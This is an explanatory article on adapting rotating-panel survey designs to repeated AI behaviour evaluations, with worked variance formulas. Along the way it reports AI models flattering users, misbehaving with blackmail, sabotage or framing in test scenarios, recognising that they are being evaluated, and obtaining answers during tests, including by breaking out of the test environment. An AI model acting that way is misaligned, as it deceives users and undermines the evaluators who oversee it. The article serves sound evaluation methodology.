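# Rotating panels and refreshment samples for AI behaviour evaluations that run continuously

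## Why do repeated AI evaluations stop measuring what they measured at first?

Companies that build AI systems, and outside bodies that check them, repeat many behaviour tests every month or with every release to see whether a behaviour is becoming more or less common. Labour-force surveys similarly ask a sample of households about work each month to track unemployment. Both face a problem that survey statisticians have worked on since the 1940s. Repeated use changes a sample, so a change in the published figure may eventually come from the sample itself.

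In a behaviour evaluation, a model responds to scenarios and a judge scores the transcripts. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 scenarios, each with a situation, a scripted conversation and written criteria for passing and failing. In one, the user defends a business with bad economics by citing experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it reverses itself because of the claimed credentials. The judge was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. On 50 scenarios that people also scored, the average human scores correlated with the AI judge's scores at 0.84, though the two agreed on pass, borderline or fail only 70% of the time.

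An *item* is one test question or scenario, a *suite* is the set of items in use at a given time, and a *wave* is one round of a repeated evaluation or survey. The evaluation is meant to estimate the *behaviour rate*, which is the share of scenarios in a defined population in which the model shows the behaviour. The suite is a sample from that population.

Behaviour evaluations often have no answer key, unlike most tests of ability. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, on the same models. The first uses an answer key to count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The second counts how often the model sides with the user's stated opinions. The third covers open-ended advice with no correct answer, so a judge decides, for instance, whether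 the model accepts a premise it should have challenged. The finished version of one small model, SmolLM3, scored 42.6%, 91.7% and 74.5% respectively. A rate therefore depends on the population of scenarios and the standard of judging, and it can change when either changes, even if the model stays the same.

### How test items reach a model

*Exposure* means any way an item, or information about it, can influence a model or its developer before the model responds. The *contamination effect* is the change that exposure causes in the model's measured score on an item. It normally raises scores on an ability test, but it would normally lower the measured rate on a test of flattery, since developers want less of that behaviour.

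The most obvious cause is training data. Developers train language models on text from much of the web, which includes published test items. Sometimes a developer includes them knowingly. Anthropic disclosed in a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained on both the public training tasks and the public test tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The scores it reported came from a separate set that it had not trained on.

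*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, gives an idea of how full exposure to test cases affects scores. It published 30% of its cases, kept 70% private, and included two systems built to exploit the split. One had the published cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt, and the other was a small open model fine-tuned on the same material. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

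A test item can be contaminated even if the training text contains only a reworded version of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact copies from syntactic contamination, where the training text differs only in form, such as the same programming request with an extra opening sentence. They count this as contamination but note that others dispute it. Contamination can also cross languages. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open models on Arabic versions of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, then tested them in English. All four improved, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.690. Min-K%++, a check that looks for unusually confident word predictions, did no better than chance at identifying the exposed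 items. The exposure was deliberate and heavy, and results on a second test, of reading comprehension, were mixed, so these figures do not estimate how much contamination inflates commercial models' scores. They do mean that passing an English-only check is weak evidence that a model has not been exposed to the test items.

An evaluator can also leak an item just by using it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) points out that a student who takes the SAT, the American college entrance exam, remembers little of it, whereas every call through a developer's interface sends the whole item to a company that may log it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect data leaking and notes that researchers sometimes send the correct labels along with the items. The testing policy in ARC Prize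 Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires providers to agree not to retain its semi-private tasks, but still allows for limited leakage over time. In June 2026, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention rule would have covered the questions.

Scores also reveal information about a test, even when its items stay secret. A developer who submits many versions and keeps the best one is selecting partly for how well it fits the quirks of that particular test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its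 win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC as a case of slow leakage, with about 10,000 scores released by 2024 for the same 100 private tasks.

It is less clear how much tuning alone inflates scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small image and language models and compared choosing settings on separate data with choosing them on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was often small compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is reassuring for picking the best model, but less so for tracking one model's rate over time, where the level matters. Each search was also limited to 30 configurations.

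Lastly, AI agents can find the answers during the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to agents that search the web as they work. For one older set, MedMCQA, agents could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Agents that found an answer were right more than 95% of the time, and the researchers estimated that this inflated scores by up to 4%.

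Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the remedy that each one defeats:

- Direct: the item itself, in whatever wording, has reached the training data. Keeping items private prevents this.
- Derivative: the item stayed private, but the training data contain the documents its author worked from.
- Temporal: the item asks for a prediction or discovery, and the model's training data already include the outcome.
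- Distributional: the item is new, but its pattern is so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the system obtains the answer during the run, from the web, from files left in the test environment or by breaking out of that environment.

They mainly claim that a private test set closes only the first. Tuning against scores fits the scheme awkwardly because it uses information about the items themselves, yet keeping the items private does not prevent it. The scheme leaves out evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test, because this recognition gives the model no information about the answer.

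For behaviour evaluations, the distributional type is probably the most troublesome, because a developer who sees a bad result has a strong reason to train on similar situations. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, sabotage or the framing of someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from look-alike scenarios cut the measured rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training replies included ethical reasoning. Yet this direct training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A different dataset, in which users ask for advice on their own dilemmas, matched the largest look-alike dataset with about 1/28 of the text and did better on a broader assessment. Researchers using only the original scenarios could not have seen that this improvement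 was more general.

### What wears out

Both the items and the judges become less reliable with repeated use, and two concepts from survey statistics apply to them. *Panel conditioning* is a change in answers or behaviour caused by having taken part before. *Attrition* is the loss of sample members over time, which biases results when those who leave differ from those who stay.

Items in an AI evaluation play the same role as households in a labour-force survey. They are the sample, and the model is what the testers want to track. Something like conditioning occurs when earlier use of an item changes the model or the developer's choices, and so changes the item's score even though its text is the same. Items also drop out because evaluators remove leaked or faulty ones, and occasionally a whole suite is retired, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If the removed items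 were the ones most likely to draw out the behaviour, the remaining items will show a lower rate of it even if the model hasn't changed.

The survey terms apply almost literally to human judges, who may learn the task, tire of it, start using AI to do it, or leave. An AI judge does not tire, but its provider may update it or the evaluator may replace it. *Judge drift* is a change over time in how a judge or panel of judges scores the same material.

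The choice of judge can affect scores considerably. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, two AI judges disagreed on 530 cases, and researchers who read those cases found sycophancy in 520 of them. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), on relationship advice, reports gaps between human and AI scores that vary with the model used as judge. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, AI judges' ratings of flattery tracked human ratings at least as well as human raters tracked one another. These comparisons suggest what might happen if an evaluator swapped one judge for another, but they do not measure how far a judge drifts over months.

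### A monthly test of flattery

A hypothetical evaluation measures how often an assistant flatters users instead of correcting them. Each month's suite holds 800 scenarios in eight *rotation groups* of 100. A rotation group is a random subset of items (or judges) that enters and leaves together. The evaluators write a large stock of scenarios in advance, divide it at random into groups, and keep each group unused until its turn. This stock is called a *sealed reserve*. A reserve can also be kept only for emergencies. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, runs its leaderboard on 500 unpublished items and holds 672 more to replace them if they leak.

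In the flattery test, one group leaves and one enters every month, whether or not any items have leaked. The incoming group is a small *refreshment sample*, meaning a new random sample from the same population, measured at the same time as a later wave of the old one. All eight groups are new in the first month, so the first ones to leave are used for fewer than eight months. From the eighth month onward, the suite has one group in its first month of use, one in its second, and so on up to the eighth. The *overlap*, the share of items common to two waves, is 700 out of 800 (87.5%) for neighbouring months, 75% for months two apart, and zero for months eight apart.

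Suppose the judges find 192 flattering replies in March, a rate of 24%, and 160 in April, a rate of 20%. Let $\theta_t$ be the behaviour rate that month $t$'s model would show over the whole population of scenarios, with no exposure and under a fixed standard of judging. The measured rate $Y_t$ is then

$$Y_t = \theta_t + S_t + C_t + J_t$$

where $S_t$ is the chance difference between this suite and the population (including luck in the individual replies), $C_t$ is the average contamination effect across the suite, and $J_t$ is the judges' departure from the fixed standard. Subtracting one month from the next gives

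$$\Delta Y = \Delta\theta + \Delta S + \Delta C + \Delta J$$

or, in words, real change in the model, chance differences between old and new items, change in the contamination effect, and judge drift. This is bookkeeping and not an empirical finding. The terms add up because each is the step from one hypothetical score to the next: the population, then this suite unexposed, then the suite as exposed, then the suite as these judges scored it. Where two causes interact, the order of the steps decides which term absorbs the interaction.

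The 4-point fall amounts to 32 replies. The assistant may really flatter less, it may have learned the expected response to 32 of the 700 scenarios that stayed in the suite, or the judges may have stopped flagging one flattering reply in six. The new items alone could hardly explain the fall. They make up an eighth of the suite, so their flattery rate would have to differ from that of the items they replaced by 32 points. A gap of 8 points would shift the suite's result by one point, and two random groups of 100 would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five at rates like these.

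| What happened (percentage points) | Real change | Old and new items | Contamination | Judge drift | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant improved | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Retained scenarios reached training | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| The judges grew lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| The assistant got worse | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |

We cannot separate these rows with one score per wave, because each score combines four unknowns. More months of data do not help, because each month adds one score and four more unknowns. A bigger suite shrinks only the chance term. Ordinary announcements have the same ambiguity. For example, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved on the previous model, and reported in the same summary that the new model could largely tell evaluations from real use.

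Separating the terms requires at least two scores from the same month. ARC Prize Foundation makes a rough comparison of this kind when it tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, although the gap would also narrow as a model approached full marks on both. The flattery test can compare rotation groups. The same model responds to the group in its first month and the group in its eighth, and the same judges score both, so real change cancels out of the difference between their scores. Judge drift also cancels out, provided the judges cannot tell which scenarios are new.

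## How do surveys decide how much of a sample to keep and how much to replace?

An evaluator can compare a rotation group in its first month with one in its eighth only if the suite mixes old and new items. The right mix depends on what the evaluator most needs to know. A labour ministry, for example, may care about this month's unemployment rate, the change since last month, or how many people found or lost work, and no single design is best for all three.

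### Four designs

The simplest option is to draw a new random sample for every wave. Nobody has taken part before, so panel conditioning cannot affect the answers, but part of any change between waves comes from chance differences between the people sampled.

A fixed panel removes that luck by returning to the same people. It also reveals individual changes that don't show up in the averages. If a flattery test used the same 800 scenarios in both months, a fall of 32 flattering replies could mean that 32 scenarios improved, or that 82 improved and 50 got worse. But panels lose members over time. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) report in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that the US Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began in 1968, had lost nearly half its original members by 1989. A monthly election panel in 2008–2009 lost 36% in under a year. A fixed panel also goes out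 of date. For example, a sample of addresses drawn ten years ago contains no houses built since then.

A third design keeps the original members and adds refreshment samples at some later waves. The US National Educational Longitudinal Study followed 21,500 eighth graders until 2000 and added refreshment samples in 1990 and 1992. Deng and colleagues point out that analysts cannot tell from the panel's data alone whether dropout has biased the results. With a refreshment sample, they can compare the two groups and use the comparison to correct for selective dropout.

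A rotating panel replaces its groups on a staggered schedule, as the flattery test does, so every wave brings a refreshment sample.

| Design | Current rate | Change between waves | Changes in individual units | Newcomers against veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample every wave | Yes | Yes, least precisely | No | No |
| Fixed panel | Less reliable with age | Yes, most precisely | Yes, over the whole period | No |
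| Panel with refreshment samples | Best at refreshed waves | Yes, precisely | Yes, over the whole period | At refreshed waves |
| Rotating panel | Yes | Yes, precisely over short intervals | Yes, while a unit stays in | At every wave |

### Four months in, eight out, four in

The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, is a rotating panel of about 60,000 households. It uses a 4-8-4 pattern, in which each household answers for four consecutive months, takes eight months off, and returns for the same four calendar months a year later.

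We can work out the overlap by labelling each group with the month it started. The January 2024 sample contains the groups that started from October 2023 to January 2024, plus the groups that started from October 2022 to January 2023 and have returned from their break. In February, the October 2023 group begins its break and the October 2022 group leaves for good. A new group and the returning February 2023 group replace them. Six of the eight groups stay, so the overlap is 75%.

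The four groups that were in their first spell in January 2024 are in their second by January 2025, so the overlap from year to year is 50%. Within that year, the overlap falls to 50% after two months and 25% after three, is zero from four to eight months, and then rises again. According to the Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse*, the pattern limits the burden on households and improves measures of change.

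The flattery test makes a different trade, with more overlap between neighbouring months (87.5%) but none from year to year.

### How overlap sharpens an estimate of change

Suppose each wave has $n$ items, and the variance of scores across items is $\sigma^2$ in both waves. Let $\pi$ be the overlap, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between an item's scores in the two waves. $\rho$ is close to 1 if the same scenarios lead to flattery each month, and zero if last month's result on a scenario doesn't help predict this month's.

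Each wave's average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two averages share $\pi n$ items, and each shared item adds $\rho\sigma^2/n^2$ to their covariance, for a total of $\pi\rho\sigma^2/n$. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_2-\bar Y_1)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}(1-\pi\rho)$$

A scenario that is unusually likely to draw out flattery raises the rate in both months, so most of its effect cancels when we subtract one month's rate from the other.

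With an overlap of 7/8 and $\rho=0.8$, $\pi\rho$ is 0.7, so overlap removes 70% of the variance of the difference between months. In the flattery test, rates of 24% and 20% imply a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.171. With two independent suites of 800, the difference would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and the 4-point fall would be borderline at 1.9 standard errors. With the overlap, the standard error is 1.1 points and the fall is 3.5 standard errors. An evaluator who drew a new suite each month would need about 2,700 scenarios a month to match that standard error.

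Taken alone, this formula favours keeping everything, since the variance is lowest when $\pi=1$.

### How much to keep for the current rate

A different mix is better for estimating the current rate. If April's suite were identical to March's, the March scores would not help us estimate April's rate, and the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. It would also be $\sigma^2/n$ if every item were new. Keeping some items and replacing the rest gives a lower variance, because we can use the March scores to check whether the retained items are typical.

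Suppose the evaluators keep 300 of March's 800 scenarios and add 500 new ones. In March the full suite had a flattery rate of 24%, but the 300 retained scenarios had 26%, so they were slightly more provoking than average. In April they score 21%. With $\rho=0.8$, we expect 0.8 of the 2-point excess to persist, so we subtract 1.6 points and get 19.4%. The 500 new scenarios score 20.2%. The adjusted figure for the retained scenarios has variance

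$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{300}+\frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{800}=0.002\,\sigma^2$$

and the new scenarios' average has variance $\sigma^2/500$, which is also $0.002\,\sigma^2$. The two are equally reliable, so we average them, for an estimate of 19.8% with variance $0.001\,\sigma^2$. That is 80% of the $\sigma^2/800$ that an independent sample would give.

The split of 300 and 500 is the best one for this $\rho$. In general, the best share to keep is

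$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

or 0.375 at $\rho=0.8$, and the variance is then $(1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/2$ times that of an independent sample. Raymond Jessen studied the two-wave problem in a farm survey in 1942, H. D. Patterson extended the theory to longer series in 1950, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* gives the standard treatment. The best share is never more than half, and it falls as $\rho$ rises because fewer retained items are then enough to link the waves. In a long series, where each estimate can draw on all the earlier ones, the best share approaches one half whatever the value of $\rho$, provided the correlation fades by a constant factor per wave. At $\rho=0.8$ that leaves 75% of the variance.

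Even the best mix of retained and new items reduces the variance of the estimated current rate by only 20–25%, compared with 70% for change. *Composite Estimation for SIPP Annual Estimates*, on a US survey of income, also found much larger gains for change than for current levels. High overlap does little harm to the estimate of the current rate. With 7/8 of the suite retained and two waves of data, the best estimate has 93% of the variance of one from an independent sample. An evaluator who mainly cares about trends therefore has good statistical reasons to keep most of the suite, as long as use does not alter the items.

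### Composite estimators

A statistical agency has many earlier waves to draw on, and it needs a rule simple enough to run every month. A *composite estimator* is such a rule. It combines this month's sample with last month's published estimate, updated by the change in the households that both months share. The Current Population Survey uses a version known as the AK estimator:

$$Y'_t=(1-K)\,\hat Y_t+K\,(Y'_{t-1}+\Delta_t)+A\,\beta_t$$

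The following steps use invented figures for the number of unemployed people:

1. Add up this month's figures from all eight rotation groups. If the six continuing groups account for 5.25 million people and the two incoming groups (one new, one back from its break) for 1.95 million, the direct estimate $\hat Y_t$ is 7.2 million.
2. Compare the six continuing groups with their own figures from last month. If their total was 5.325 million, it fell by 0.075 million. Scaling from six groups to eight gives a change $\Delta_t$ of −0.1 million.
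3. Add that change to last month's composite estimate $Y'_{t-1}$. If this was 7.0 million, the updated figure is 6.9 million.
4. Subtract a third of the continuing groups' total from the incoming groups' total, because there are three times as many continuing groups. The difference $\beta_t$ is 1.95 − 1.75 = 0.2 million.
5. Combine the pieces. With $K=0.4$ and $A=0.3$, the estimate is 0.6 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 6.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 7.14 million.

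*Current Population Survey TP77*, the survey's technical manual from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Census Bureau, gives those values of $K$ and $A$ for unemployment. For employment, $K$ is 0.7 and $A$ is 0.4. The agencies reviewed many series and chose the values that minimised the variance of month-to-month change. The higher $K$ for employment makes sense if people's employment is steadier than their unemployment, since last month's answers then predict this month's better. The $A$ term reduces variance and offsets part of the rotation group bias that Krueger, Mas and Niu (2014) traced over four decades in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*.

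The composite estimator works only where consecutive samples overlap. The survey asks about earnings only in a household's fourth and eighth interviews, so no household answers those questions two months in a row. For earnings, the agencies pool three or twelve months of data instead.

An AI evaluator should not copy the constants, because they suit American households and because a composite estimate accumulates bias. Suppose each further month of exposure lowers the flattery rate on a retained scenario by $b$ points. Every monthly change measured on retained scenarios is then too low by $b$, and last month's estimate already contains the earlier errors. Without the $A$ term, the extra bias settles at $Kb/(1-K)$, on top of any contamination in the direct estimate. If $b$ is one point, the extra bias is 0.7 points at $K=0.4$ and 2.3 points at $K=0.7$.

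### How strongly do two models' scores correlate?

All these gains depend on $\rho$, which in an AI evaluation is the correlation across items between the scores of two models, such as March's assistant and April's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits a model's score on an item into its average over many attempts and the luck of a single attempt. Two models' averages tend to correlate because both find the same items hard, but their luck is independent. So $\rho$ is higher when the evaluator averages several replies to each item. (The correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 in Miller's example come from two invented models and are not evidence.)

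The broadest measurements come from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the difference between two models' scores on an item had about the same variance as one model's score. If each model's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so this rule of thumb implies a $\rho$ of about 0.5 for single replies. An overlap of 7/8 then removes 44% of the variance of a change, well short of 70%.

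Averaging several replies per item can close much of the gap. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the error from randomness in the answers. Together with the rule of thumb, this implies a $\rho$ of at least 0.83 after enough averaging. If the ratio is exactly one half, an evaluator would need 16 replies per item to reach 0.8. But four replies would give most of the benefit. At 7/8 overlap, they would cut the variance of the estimated change to 47% of its single-reply value, compared with 33% for sixteen.

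Weaker models on a multiple-choice test give a lower correlation. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The published variance components imply an average $\rho$ of about 0.35. Each model answered only 24–29% of the questions correctly, and guessing probably lowers the correlation. Wang also saw lower correlations on guessable tests when models scored near chance.

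Successive versions of one assistant may correlate more strongly with each other than rival companies' models do, but an evaluator can't count on it. Rough estimates from the standard errors in Mandujano Reyes's comparison put the correlation at about 0.50 between Yi-6B and its chat version, and 0.26 between a Qwen model and a Mistral model. But the three Mistral versions correlate with one another at only 0.37 to 0.39, no more than one of them does with Yi-6B. A release that retrains the behaviour under test could lower $\rho$ further.

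Wang's measurements all come from tests with correct answers, and results for flattery may differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies paired comparison to models' dispositions and includes a control that compares two samples from the same model. The team behind the flattery test could measure its own $\rho$ by correlating March's and April's scores on the 700 retained scenarios. For a rare behaviour, $\rho$ might be low. If a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios, and in different ones each time, $\rho$ is near zero and overlap has almost no benefit.

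The formulas also assume that items are independent, which fails when a suite contains several versions of one scenario. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with related questions. The correct errors, which account for the grouping, were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large as those that ignore it. The largest ratio was for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Versions of one scenario should therefore enter and leave the suite together, and the evaluator should treat them as one unit when calculating standard errors.

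### Precision against exposure

If a suite replaces a fixed share of its items each month, each item stays for $1/(1-\pi)$ months. Higher overlap means fewer new scenarios to write, but longer exposure for each one. For a suite of 800:

| Overlap between months | Months each scenario stays | New scenarios a year | Variance of change left at ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9,600 | 100% | 100% |
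| 50% | 2 | 4,800 | 75% | 60% |
| 75% | 4 | 2,400 | 63% | 40% |
| 87.5% | 8 | 1,200 | 56% | 30% |

Raising the share of scenarios kept from 75% to 87.5% doubles the time each one stays in use, from four months to eight. This removes a quarter of the remaining variance at $\rho=0.8$, but only a tenth at $\rho=0.5$. An evaluator who collects one reply per scenario may therefore be accepting four extra months of exposure for a very small reduction in variance.

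The 4-8-4 pattern would not help AI evaluations much. A household may forget its earlier answers during the eight months off, but a break does not remove a scenario from a provider's logs. The break also gives the developer time to train another model on the scenario, whose last use comes 15 months after its first.

The most precise estimate of change also relies most heavily on exposed items. The simple difference between two months' rates is not the best available estimate. A better one measures the change on the retained scenarios, measures the gap between the new scenarios and those they replaced, and weights the two results by their precision. Its variance is

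$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1-(1-\pi)\rho}$$

which at $\pi=7/8$ and $\rho=0.8$ is 22% of the variance with independent samples, compared with 30% for the simple difference. But it puts 97% of the weight on the retained scenarios.

Suppose April's assistant is the first whose training data included earlier suites, and its flattery rate is 2 points lower on the 700 retained scenarios but unchanged on all others. The weighted estimate would show a fall of 1.9 points with a standard error of just under one point, which most analysts would accept as a real improvement. Two independent, unexposed suites would show no change on average, though with a standard error about twice as large.

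## Does being asked repeatedly change the answers, and by how much?

Estimates of change from retained items assume that repeated use does not alter those items. Labour-force surveys can test the same assumption about households. If repeated interviews do not affect the answers, all eight rotation groups of the Current Population Survey should give the same unemployment rate in any month, apart from chance.

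Barbara Bailar showed in 1975, using data from 1968 to 1972, that measured unemployment was highest among households giving their first interview and those giving their fifth, just after an eight-month break. Survey statisticians call this *rotation group bias*, a systematic difference between groups in the same wave that depends on how long each has been in the sample. Krueger and colleagues found that it grew between 1976 and 2014. In 1976–1980, unemployment averaged 7.3% in the first group and 6.8% in the eighth. In the first half of 2014, the two rates were 7.5% and 6.1%, a gap of 1.4 points, or about two million people, when the official rate was 6.5%.

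The groups hardly differ in how many people have jobs, but they do differ in how many people without jobs report looking for one, which is usually what separates the unemployed from those outside the labour force. If 7 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops reporting a job search, that person is no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force. The unemployment rate falls from 7% to 6.1% (6 out of 99), although nobody has found work.

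### Dropping out or answering differently

Attrition could produce such a gap without anyone changing an answer. If 2 of the 7 unemployed people and 5 of the 93 employed people stop responding, the unemployment rate among the 93 people who remain is 5 out of 93, or 5.4%. Panel conditioning could produce the same gap even if everyone kept responding.

The history of the US survey gives some evidence for both. In 1994 the agencies reworded questions, moved to computer-assisted interviews and began carrying some answers forward from one interview to the next. Nonresponse rose by about two percentage points at the same time. Krueger and colleagues summarise the bias as the average percentage fall in measured unemployment with each further interview, which was 0.8% in 1976–1993 and 1.9% from 1994 onwards. Allowing for a steady trend, they estimate that the bias jumped by 0.65 percentage points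 after 1993, or by 0.35 points after controlling for nonresponse. They conclude that higher nonresponse explains up to 45% of the jump, but warn that a correlation over time does not prove the cause.

Dropping out cannot explain the whole gap, though, so something about the interviews themselves must affect the answers. In data since 1994, measured unemployment falls by 2.1% per interview among people who answered all eight, as steeply as among people who missed at least one.

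Halpern-Manners and Warren (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, conclude that being interviewed repeatedly changes people's answers, an effect called panel conditioning. They linked the records of household heads who were first interviewed between January 2007 and June 2010, then compared each person's answers across months and the answers of people with different amounts of interview experience. Experienced respondents were more likely to report having left the labour force. Neither attrition nor the switch between in-person and telephone interviews accounted for the result.

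Krueger and colleagues doubt that repeated questions about job search are the main cause of the bias. They found a large bias even among people who had just become unemployed, many of whom had a job at the previous interview and so were not asked those questions. This is good evidence against one form of conditioning, but these people may still have learned from earlier interviews how the survey works, or grown tired of it.

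Other countries' surveys show that the bias is avoidable. Canadian households answer for six consecutive months, and between 1976 and 2010 their measured unemployment did not fall as they completed more interviews, although an earlier Canadian study did find some rotation effects. Canada's nonresponse rate was also low, at just under 5% in 2005. But response rates cannot fully explain the difference between countries, because Britain's are lower than America's and its bias is less than half as large. In late 2010, 63.5% of eligible British households responded in the first rotation group and 44.4% in the fifth.

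### What a refreshment sample can separate

The US comparisons use groups that differ in both experience and dropout. In *Can I Use a Panel?*, Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007) used data from a Dutch internet panel to work out how much a refreshment sample can reveal about conditioning alone. In February 2004, 7.6% of the panel's members had heard of a particular pensions foundation. A year later, 16.5% of the remaining members had heard of it, compared with 11.3% of a refreshment sample. Awareness in the population had therefore risen by 3.7 points, and the other 5.2 points came from conditioning, attrition or both.

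The missing information is how the people who left would have answered. Let $a$ be the share who left, $v$ the rate among those who stayed, and $f$ the rate in the refreshment sample. If everyone who left would have answered no, the rate for the complete original sample would be $(1-a)v$. If they would all have answered yes, it would be $(1-a)v+a$. So the conditioning effect must satisfy

$$(1-a)v-f \;\le\; \text{conditioning effect} \;\le\; (1-a)v+a-f$$

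Because the panel had lost 10.7% of its members, the effect could be anywhere from 3.4 to 14.2 points. Even the lower figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, so conditioning caused at least some of the gap. Members had probably noticed or looked up the foundation after the first survey mentioned it.

Higher attrition makes the method much less informative. When people were asked whether they knew what campylobacter is (a bacterium that causes food poisoning), 28.1% of veterans and 21.9% of newcomers did. But 18.8% of the original sample had left, so the conditioning effect could be anywhere from 0.9 to 19.7 points. To get a single figure, the researchers had to make an assumption about the leavers, for example that they would have answered like stayers who gave the same first answer. Under that assumption, conditioning explains nearly all of the gap.

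Das and colleagues found significant gaps of 5 to 7 points on three of four knowledge questions. The fourth asked about salmonella, which 97% of people already claimed to know about. They found no significant gaps on behaviour, attitudes or expectations, but those tests could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. For instance, veterans were 3.9 points higher on whether they had thought about their pension in the past year, with a standard error of about 2.4.

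### Small on average, but in either direction

The largest experiment on interview frequency found little effect. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, randomly assigned 5,598 members of a German panel to extra weekly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic for 16 weeks. Another 799 stayed on the normal schedule of one survey every two months. The groups differed significantly in 21 of 112 later comparisons, but only 5 of those differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests and for demographic differences. Four of the five concerned COVID-19 directly. People who took the weekly surveys rated the personal threat from the virus 0.8 points lower on an 11-point scale, but reported more general concern about it.

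That correction is strict. Without it, 21 of 112 tests were significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance if the surveys had no effect. These uncorrected differences were more common for questions closer to the subject of the weekly surveys. They appeared in 36% of tests that mentioned COVID-19, 21% of tests on other repeated topics, and 11% of unrelated tests. Small effects on related questions therefore seem likely. The experiment could not measure the effect of a first interview, because everyone in it was already an experienced panel member.

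Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, combined 154 comparisons from 19 reports on sensitive questions. The average effect was very small and not statistically significant. Effects were weaker when more time had passed between surveys, but the number of earlier surveys made little difference. Some individual studies found medium or large effects in opposite directions, which an average near zero can hide.

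The direction of the effect can differ between surveys. In late 2011 Israel's statistics bureau ran its old quarterly labour-force survey alongside a new monthly one that used the same questionnaire. Monthly households answered in four consecutive months, while quarterly households answered only in the first and fourth. *Do Monthly Labor Force Surveys Affect Interviewees' Labor Market Behavior?* (Etkes, 2014) compared the two groups' Jewish respondents. Among people who answered for themselves, the two extra interviews raised measured labour-force participation by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The effect was smaller and not significant for people whose relatives answered for them, as we would expect if an interview mainly affects the person interviewed. In the US survey, repeated interviews seem to lower participation, so an American estimate could not have corrected the Israeli figures,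 even though the new Israeli survey copied the American rotation pattern.

### When the bias cancels

A biased rate can still give the right trend if the bias stays the same. Bailar argued that estimates of monthly change are unbiased when each group's bias adds a constant number of points to the rate. Solon (1986), in *Effects of Rotation Group Bias on Estimation of Unemployment*, replied that these estimates are biased when the bias multiplies the rate, and gave evidence against the assumption that it adds a constant.

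Suppose true unemployment rises from 6% to 8%. Half of each month's sample are new respondents, who report accurately, and half are repeat respondents, who underreport unemployment.

| Veterans' bias | Veterans, month 1 | Veterans, month 2 | Whole sample, month 1 | Whole sample, month 2 | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
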